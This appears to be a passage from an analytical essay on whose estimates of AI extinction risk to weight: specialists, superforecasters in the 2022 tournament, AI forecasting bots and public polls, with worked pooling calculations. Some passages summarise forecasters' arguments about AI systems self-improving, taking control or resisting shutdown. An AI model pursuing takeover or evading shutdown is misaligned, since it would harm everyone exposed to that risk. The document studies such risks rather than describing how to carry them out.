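Another survey, of 75 people mostly from similar organisations, appeared at about the same time and found a mean estimate of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Specialists may know the arguments better than other AI researchers do, but their pooled estimate still depends on which organisations the survey contacts and which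 answer options it offers.

### Which specialists to favour

The argument from expertise does not say which expertise. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, to several kinds of expert in 2022. Grace and colleagues list the results with 95% confidence intervals:

| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Median | 95% confidence interval |
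|---|---|---|
| General existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1% to 4% |

The intervals overlap, and the general existential risk group had only fifteen people. But people who study nuclear war and pandemics have studied catastrophic failure, and they gave the lowest median of the three groups. Yampolskiy could object that they study the wrong catastrophe, but if a specialist in emergency exits doesn't need to know much about cement, a specialist in disasters might not need to know much about neural networks.

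Forecasting transformative AI draws on neuroscience, economic history, philosophy and probability as well as AI, and Karnofsky concludes that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert in it. He also agrees with sceptics that the people who discuss it are a small, homogeneous and insular group.

Some of the most worried specialists don't ask for deference either. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI, treats the disagreement as a sign of an immature field. It argues that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. The three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI disagree about its danger, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning of it and Yann LeCun dismissing it. The supplement advises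 readers to judge the arguments for themselves. If the field is that immature, working in AI safety is only weak evidence of expertise about the risk.

An organiser could instead give extra weight to anyone who can show that they know the main arguments on both sides, whatever their job or conclusions. That would avoid the circularity of counting only people who already accept the danger. An academic who has published a careful critique of the intelligence explosion would count as a specialist, and a safety researcher who could not explain that critique would not.

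## The case for weighting proven forecasters

Someone can know every argument about AI risk and still judge the probabilities badly. Supporters of proven forecasters consider judging probabilities a separate skill that tournaments can measure, and would give most of the weight to people who have demonstrated it.

### How forecasters earn the title

Tetlock and colleagues gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments they ran with US government funding. Participants spent a year or two putting probabilities on questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a certain country would see protests.

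Such tournaments need a score that rewards honesty. A common choice is the Brier score, the same squared distance (p − x)² that measured the linear pool's error, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster's real credence is q, the score she can expect from stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p = q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or playing safe. Over enough questions luck mostly evens out, and the scores show whose probabilities deserve trust on questions of that kind.

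The best argument for superforecasters is that forecasting skill seems to carry over from one subject to another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes them as well calibrated on economic output, elections and pandemics. It also notes that talented amateurs beat public health professionals on many short-term questions about COVID-19, although the professionals surely knew more about disease. And unlike AI developers and safety researchers, most superforecasters don't have careers that depend on whether AI is safe or dangerous.

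It is much less clear whether the skill extends to very small probabilities. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger says that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. In 2022, the median probability given for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Part of the difficulty is that the Brier score barely penalizes errors of this size. By the formula above, a person who says 3% when the right answer is 0.38% loses only 0.0007 per question on average, almost sixty times less than the 0.04 lost by a person who says 60% when the right answer is 40%. Someone could therefore qualify as a superforecaster while being poor at distinguishing such small probabilities.

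### The 2022 tournament

Karger and Tetlock set up the XPT because they could find no systematic survey of what experts and accurate forecasters thought about threats to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022, and superforecasters made up about half of the participants. The tournament had 59 questions, as Matt Clancy notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and four stages:

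1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each had both kinds of member, and participants debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers hoped this would reward people for persuading each other with good arguments.

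Everyone had to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction, and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these final medians for the 88 superforecasters and about thirty AI experts who answered:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
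|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The general existential-risk experts gave a still higher estimate of 4.75% for extinction by 2100. Several hundred members of the public, whom the organisers recruited online for a separate survey, gave a median of 2%. So superforecasters were the least worried of these groups by a wide margin. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036 is over 300 times the superforecasters' median for 2050.

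Averaging the superforecasters' and AI experts' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 with equal weights gives 1.7%, while giving superforecasters 90% of the weight gives 0.6%. Such a difference can matter a great deal in practice. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to study whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, and Rodriguez says Clancy's results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises trying both groups' forecasts and being less confident in any conclusion that holds for only one. He also warns that both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

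Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The LEAP panel has since surveyed superforecasters again.

### Why superforecasters gave lower numbers

The tournament gives some evidence that experts in catastrophe are not simply more alarmed than superforecasters about everything. If they were, superforecasters would be a useful corrective. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters had a frequency to start from. The two groups disagreed where no such frequency exists, which is also where a forecaster's record is least informative.

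Hadshar summarises the arguments the teams recorded. People with low estimates thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. People with high estimates replied that an AI system might improve itself until it found a way, that it might need to succeed only once, and that companies would hand over control to AI because it was efficient.

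A record of forecasting elections or gold prices does not directly test any of these arguments. Karger describes an exchange in which an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. That objection is reasonable, but it applies to almost any estimate on the subject, including low ones.

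The two groups did not differ much about when advanced AI would arrive, but they differed much more about its effects. The superforecasters' median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

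In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply. After four years of rapid progress, that looks far too low, so it matters whether their low estimates of extinction depended on it. The survey also asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% in the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction by AI. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%.

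Hadshar presents this as a more than fourfold increase in the superforecasters' estimate once they assume AGI. But the survey question did not require AI to be the cause, and superforecasters and experts also gave medians of 1% and 6% in the main tournament for extinction from any cause. The broader wording might account for the whole increase. Even when both groups assumed AGI, the typical superforecaster's estimate was still a sixth of the AI experts', so the superforecasters' expectations about timing explain only a small part of the gap.

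*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports minimal convergence over the tournament as a whole, despite months of debate. Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 did move somewhat, falling from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. Karger thinks the change could reflect persuasion or simply the news at the time.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller debate between eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. Over eight weeks the two groups' estimates barely converged, although Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well.

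Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also surprisingly close. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction and the death of half the population in a disaster caused by AI. A supporter of proven forecasters who quotes 0.1% should therefore quote the deadline with it, because these sceptics thought that AI might well end badly, though not soon.

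### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, or ever if humanity dies out. Karger and Tetlock instead used reciprocal scoring. In its basic form, the organisers divide proven forecasters into two separate teams, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. Forecasters win bigger prizes for closer predictions. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

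When forecasters are rewarded for matching each other, each one's answer depends on what she expects the others to say, as Karger and colleagues show with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three might settle on zero, because once they agree on a number, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

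Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the work, and that everyone believes people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work to match her. It is hard to believe that careful people will agree about AI extinction, because superforecasters and AI experts spent months on the question and their medians still differed by a factor of eight.

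A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic will do best by predicting that team's optimistic answer and withholding her own view. Someone with unusual information may leave it out for the same reason. Karger and colleagues answer that proven forecasters are unlikely to share a bias, and that big teams will usually find such information. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

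Reciprocal scoring has passed one good test. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of scoring in an experiment using questions with verifiable answers. People under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. But success on verifiable questions is only indirect evidence about forecasts for 2100.

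In the XPT, participants gave their own long-run forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers could then compare people who predicted others well with people who did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the better predictors gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar gives the AI medians for the top fifth of each group, which was sixteen superforecasters and only five AI experts:

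| Group | Catastrophe by 2100, whole group | Catastrophe by 2100, top fifth | Extinction by 2100, whole group | Extinction by 2100, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores measure good judgement about the distant future, an organiser should put the risk of extinction at well below 1%, and the best-scoring AI experts would agree.

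Critics can object that the measure rewards conformity. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who puts extinction at 20% will probably overestimate everyone else's forecasts and score badly, whether or not 20% is right. This seems to have happened in the XPT, where the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. At the Summit on Existential Security, where attendees were far more worried, the optimists would have scored badly for the same reason.

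Superforecasters' better scores also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

Conformity doesn't explain everything, because it should favour people close to their group's median, and the best-scoring superforecasters were well below theirs on extinction. But with sixteen people, that could be chance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who invented the method, advise researchers in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* to treat such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies", and to trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or predict real outcomes. Nobody has shown this for forecasts of extinction, so an organiser has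 little basis for using reciprocal scores as weights.

### Good forecasters with a high estimate

Forecasters with good records do not all give low numbers. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. That is almost twelve times the XPT superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI.

However, Samotsvety's forecasters estimated the chance of AI taking control, which is closer to disempowerment than to mass death, and they assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI systems capable of planning a takeover. The assumption makes little difference, because a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would only lower their estimate from 25% to 22.5%. The difference in outcome matters more, because an AI system might take over without killing a tenth of humanity. But even if only half of all takeovers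 killed that many people within five years, Samotsvety's adjusted figure would imply about an 11% chance of catastrophe, five times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

Samotsvety's members have a claim to be proven forecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that the blogger Scott Alexander, who runs an annual forecasting contest, singled out Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus for their strong performance. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. In Hadshar's comparison, Metaculus users put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4% and of extinction at 1.9%. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample and that social ties between forecasters may have influenced it.

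An organiser could prefer the XPT because it had 88 superforecasters and paid them for careful work, or Samotsvety because its members may have known more about AI, but neither reason concerns track records. A rule that weights forecasters only by past accuracy cannot choose between these groups unless one has a clearly better record on relevant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found no correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so accuracy has not so far helped to choose among their estimates either.

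Superforecasters are not consistently careful with extreme probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven XPT participants put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero, and that six of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, a credence of zero means that no evidence could change their minds. They may have been rounding a tiny number, but the difference between zero and one in a million is the kind of distinction for which supporters want to rely on superforecasters' judgement.

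### AI systems as forecasters

If accurate past forecasts earn a forecaster more weight, it shouldn't matter whether the forecaster is human. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI system had won it before.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

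Neither result is much evidence about catastrophe. Metaculus could score these forecasts because the questions had answers within months. AI systems have now shown roughly the skill that earned superforecasters their title, but for both groups it is uncertain whether that skill extends to rare events decades away. A supporter who accepts a short-run record from people has no obvious reason to reject one from AI systems. The AI forecast that Harford described, of under 5% for about a billion deaths by 2050, is compatible with the superforecasters' 0.73% for a similar death toll, but also with a risk several times higher.

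Counting AI systems is harder than counting people. Anyone can run a thousand copies of one model, and bots from different teams may depend on the same few models and so make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, ten bots are worth about 1.2. An organiser who gave each bot the same weight as a person would be counting much the same judgement ten times.

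AI systems learn from human writing, including published estimates of AI risk, and the companies that build them can influence how they talk about the dangers of the companies' own technology. These are good reasons to give AI systems less weight than their scores suggest. But they concern independence and motive rather than accuracy, and an organiser who accepts them should apply the same concerns to people. Superforecasters discuss their forecasts with each other, so 88 of them are also worth fewer than 88 independent judgements.

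## The case that public estimates carry information

AI researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters belong to fairly small circles whose members read and argue with each other. If the members of a circle share a mistake, adding more of them to the estimate won't correct it, but adding outsiders might. This argument for including the general public is about accuracy, and is separate from any right people may have to be counted because they bear the risk. It works only if the public's answers are meaningful as probabilities and the public makes different mistakes from the specialists.

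### Polls on AI destroying humanity

YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that respondents rated the likelihood of several statements, including "AI will destroy humanity". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey of registered voters for the online magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico within a week of Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* followed on 30 September 2026.

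| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
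| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The share of worried Americans ranges from 27% to 73%, depending on the poll. Opinion may have shifted after the warnings of September 2026, but the wording surely matters too. A risk can be "moderate" without being "likely", and people can be very concerned about something they think improbable, as many parents are about kidnapping. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both questions were about likelihood. Perhaps some people think AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone.

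Other polls ask about harm, which can fall far short of extinction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults, and half of them thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition set by the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

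### Turning words into probabilities

A linear pool needs a probability from each person, and none of these polls collected one. To include the polls, an organiser would have to assign a probability to each phrase.

In the Politico poll, 37% of respondents chose "almost certain" or "significant" and another 26% chose "moderate", so the median respondent chose "moderate". The public's median probability is therefore whatever "moderate risk" means. A surgeon might use the phrase for a 2% chance of death and an investor for a 20% chance of a loss. The mean depends on the other phrases as well:

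| Answer | Share of respondents | First conversion | Second conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| Significant | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 26% | 20% | 2% |
| Anything else | 37% | 2% | 0.1% |
| **Mean** | | **32%** | **18%** |

Both conversions are defensible, and the poll gives no reason to prefer either. Most of the second mean comes from people who chose "almost certain". If they meant it literally, their answers alone add about 15 percentage points to the mean, and the public is far more pessimistic than any group in the XPT.

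They may not have meant it literally. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain calculates that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI among those two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may believe that politicians can't do anything about extinction, or that it is centuries away. But many probably chose "likely" to express unease, without having a probability above one half in mind.

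Pollsters could define terms such as "very likely," which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for a chance of 90% or more. Readers' interpretations match the panel's definitions best when the number appears next to the phrase. A pollster who put numbers next to the phrases would in effect be asking for a probability.

Questions about concern are even less suitable, because concern depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned. Rankings show which outcomes people think are more likely, but not how likely they think each one is. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adult citizens picked up to three most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% included nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who puts extinction by nuclear war at 6% could easily give the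 same answer as someone who puts it at 0.006%.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for their estimates as percentages. Their medians were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the 6% and 3% that the tournament's experts gave.

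The institute then put the question to people from the same sample in a different way. It first showed them examples of improbable events with their odds, such as being killed by lightning. Then it asked them to express the chance of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median answer for extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.0000067%. This is lower than the first median by a factor of

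0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

The answer format may have caused much of the drop. People tend to give percentages as whole numbers, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely will probably write 1% or 5%. People know "1 in X" odds from lotteries, where X is often in the millions. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction also sounds more alarming than a 0.1% chance, although they are equal.

The examples may also have pulled the answers down. A person's lifetime chance of being killed by lightning is roughly 1 in 300,000, and someone who has just read that may feel that extinction should be even rarer. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where people's estimates move towards a number they have recently seen. The follow-up survey changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which mattered more. A better experiment would also have some people answer in percentages after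 seeing rare events, and others answer as "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

The second median is almost certainly too low, even though respondents gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. It was supposed to cover every cause of extinction, including war and AI, yet it is only a six-hundredth of the 0.004% that experts and superforecasters gave for asteroids and other causes outside human control. The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no particular number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was very improbable, and wrote down a probability that looked very small in the format they were given.

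How the organiser lays out the answer box can greatly change an aggregate estimate. Extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, so if respondents are consistent, their median for it in the second format can't be above 1 in 15 million. Averaging the AI experts' 3% with the public's 2% gives 2.5%, while averaging it with 1 in 15 million gives about 1.5%, half the experts' figure.

The same doubt applies to experts, since the institute did not try the second format on the tournament's participants. They were probably less susceptible to the format than the public, because many of the experts already had a figure in mind and superforecasters have practice with small numbers. Superforecasters gave answers as low as 0.0001% when asked in percentages, so the format didn't confine them to whole numbers. ESPAI's respondents seem more susceptible, since few had thought much about the subject and their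 medians were all round numbers.

However, experts could be "less susceptible" than the public and still be strongly affected. If the second format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 0.03%. Anchoring could also have affected them even if the format stayed the same. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, close to the AI experts' own medians. That may be a coincidence, but the experiment on the public is a good reason to check.

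### When a crowd does better than its members

Someone who wants to include the public can accept that most individual answers are poor and still expect a good average. The oldest argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each person has the same probability p of voting correctly, independently of everyone else. The probability that the majority is right is then

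Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, this approaches 1 as the group grows. When p is 0.55, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 people about 99.9% of the time. If p is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

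The theorem gives absurd results when applied to the polls. Suppose every respondent had an independent 55% chance of being right about whether AI will destroy humanity. In the Yahoo News poll, about 938 people thought it likely and 832 did not, a margin of 106. Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds of destruction by 0.55/0.45, so the whole margin multiplies them by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁶, which is more than a billion. By the same calculation, The Argument's poll, in which only 27% thought extinction likely, would imply with even greater certainty that humanity will survive. These results contradict each other, so the assumptions must be wrong.

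The assumption that people do better than chance is doubtful. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half of respondents accurately judged how well AI can deceive people, and even fewer accurately judged its ability to avoid being shut down. These questions are about what AI can already do, and it would be odd if people who mostly get them wrong were mostly right about how AI will eventually affect humanity.

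The identity behind the linear pool is more useful here because probabilities are numbers rather than votes. With equal weights, the squared error of the pooled estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance.

Suppose the right probability, given all the evidence, is 5%, and three people say 1%, 4% and 13%. Their squared errors, in squared percentage points, are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27. Their mean answer is 6%, and the squared distances from it are 25, 4 and 49, so the variance is 26. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives the crowd's squared error, 27 − 26 = 1. This matches the mean being one point off, and only the person who said 4% came as close.

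Now suppose all three have watched the same frightening documentary, and each raises their estimate by ten points, to 11%, 14% and 23%. The average squared error rises to 147, but the variance is still 26 because the answers are no further apart than before. The crowd's mean is eleven points too high, which gives a squared error of 121. Averaging removes the differences between the three people but leaves the bias they share. A shared bias can be large. In the answer-format experiment, a new layout moved the median of a whole sample by a factor of 750,000.

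Diversity doesn't always help, though people sometimes read the identity as proof that it does. A higher variance means a bigger subtraction, but a diverse crowd may also have a higher average error. If a fourth person joins the original three and says 46%, the variance rises from 26 to about 320, and the average squared error from 27 to about 441. The mean is now 16%, again eleven points too high.

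The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different argument for diversity in 2004. In their computer model, problem-solvers look for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each one checks the values at a few fixed distances ahead, moves if it finds a higher one, and stops when it can't improve. The next one starts where it stopped. Teams of randomly chosen problem-solvers often beat teams of those that did best alone, because the best ones tend to check similar distances and get stuck in the same places.

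By analogy, lay people might notice something about AI that all the specialists have missed. But the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model can see whether a new value is higher than the old one, whereas nobody can check whether a new estimate of extinction risk is better than the last. Poll respondents also don't build on each other's answers. Hong and Page's result is therefore a better argument for having lay people and specialists discuss the question together than for averaging their estimates.

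A simple calculation shows what the public would have to contribute. Let e be the specialists' error and l the public's, each positive if the estimate is too high and negative if it is too low. If the public gets weight w, the combined error is

(1 − w)e + wl

Giving the public a small weight makes the estimate more accurate only if the truth and the public's answer are both above or both below the specialists' estimate. An organiser who starts from the AI experts' 3% doesn't know whether the public's answer is higher or lower. The public's answers in percentages would lower the estimate slightly, its answers as "1 in X" would lower it a lot, and either conversion of the Politico poll would raise it.

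### Different blind spots, or the same news?

The best argument for counting the public's estimates is that most people have no career or funding that depends on AI being safe or dangerous. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who do have such a stake. The public may also worry about different risks than specialists do. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many specialists concentrate on AI systems that escape human control. If specialists pay too little attention to deliberate misuse, the public's answers could help correct that.

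But outsiders may not judge the danger very differently. YouGov surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens in early 2026 for *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), and 16% of them had worked in the technology industry. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation* reports that 43% of those who had worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. This gives no sign that working in the industry makes people complacent or that outsiders see a danger insiders miss, although most technology workers don't build AI.

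Critics reply that lay people mostly get their views from the same news coverage, so their errors are not independent. The Politico poll took place days after Hubinger's warning made headlines. According to The Express Tribune, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. If someone rates the risk as significant because Hubinger does, their estimate adds no new information to a pool that already includes Hubinger's.

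Even a modest correlation between people's errors makes a large sample much less informative. If the correlation between any two respondents' errors is 0.1, the formula for correlated forecasters implies that the 2,064 people in the Politico poll are about as informative as ten independent ones. Polling the whole country would not raise that number above ten, because the limit is one divided by the correlation.

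Americans do not all react to the news in the same way, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Political loyalty probably explains more of this split than any difference in what the two groups know about AI, so this kind of independence doesn't improve an aggregate estimate. President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, and if he changed his mind, many conservatives might change theirs without learning anything new about the technology.

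Lay people also have some first-hand experience of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of US adults had used it at least a few times in the past month, and these users may have noticed how often it makes things up or ignores instructions. That is evidence about today's systems, but the probability of extinction depends on much more than that.

The public's probabilities deserve little weight in an estimate meant to be accurate, unless the public proves to forecast well on questions that organisers can check. People's reasons could be more useful. If a pollster asked people why they expect a disaster, specialists could search the replies for dangers they had overlooked, and a good reason would count even if only one respondent in two thousand gave it.

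## The case that those who bear the risk should be counted

People who forecast badly may still have a claim to be heard about AI catastrophe, because they would be among its victims. This is an argument from fairness, so it would hold even if the public's estimates added nothing to accuracy.

### A right not to be put at risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that people have a moral right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car, so Hansson looks for the conditions that override it.

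Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson rejects this rule because it lets a factory poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gains enough. Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would be too strict, since a pedestrian who gains nothing from a stranger's car journey could forbid it. Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers who endanger others also accept danger from them, and nearly everyone gains from the roads.

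Advanced AI fits the proposal badly, because only a few companies can expose everybody to a risk of extinction, and nobody else can expose them to a similar one in return. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) distinguishes three roles that people can have in relation to a risk (being exposed to it, benefiting from it and deciding about it) and looks for troubling combinations of them. A senior manager at an AI company has all three roles, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot is exposed to the risk, and perhaps benefits if AI leads to better medicines, but has no part in the decision.

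The farmer can't have a veto, though. Hansson points out that if every risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, people would block each other's plans and society would come to a standstill. Theorists of democracy offer a vote instead. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people who share a world and disagree about how to run it can publicly treat each other as equals only if each has an equal say. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that someone may know better than everyone else what should happen, but it doesn't follow that the others must obey. He calls assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy.

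Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) defends democracy on different grounds, arguing that large and diverse groups tend to make better decisions. Landemore relies partly on Hong and Page's model, so her argument depends on crowds being accurate. It can't support the claim that people who bear the risk should be counted whether or not their estimates are accurate.

Hansson, Christiano and Estlund make a strong case that a handful of companies are putting billions of people in danger without their agreement, and that no amount of expertise entitles the companies, or a panel of specialists, to settle the matter for everyone else. But if people should be counted because they bear the risk, polls of Americans are a poor way to count them, because US adults are about 3% of the world's population and future generations can't answer a survey.

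### The probability, the threshold and the decision

"A say" could mean a say in any of three things:

- the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe
- the threshold, which is the highest probability that people should accept in return for AI's benefits
- the decision to continue, slow or stop development

A simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose that continuing brings a benefit B if there is no catastrophe and a loss L if there is one, and that stopping counts as zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of continuing is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive when

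p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 1% for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good, and 10% for someone who thinks it would be nine times as bad. These two people could agree that p is 5% and still disagree about whether to continue, and no further fact about AI would settle that disagreement.

The democratic argument applies most clearly to the threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be before it no longer violates anyone's rights. Hansson discusses this question and finds that no theory of rights supplies a figure. Someone has to choose one, and a career in machine learning or forecasting doesn't make a person especially qualified to do so. The argument also applies to the decision, because everyone has to live with the result.

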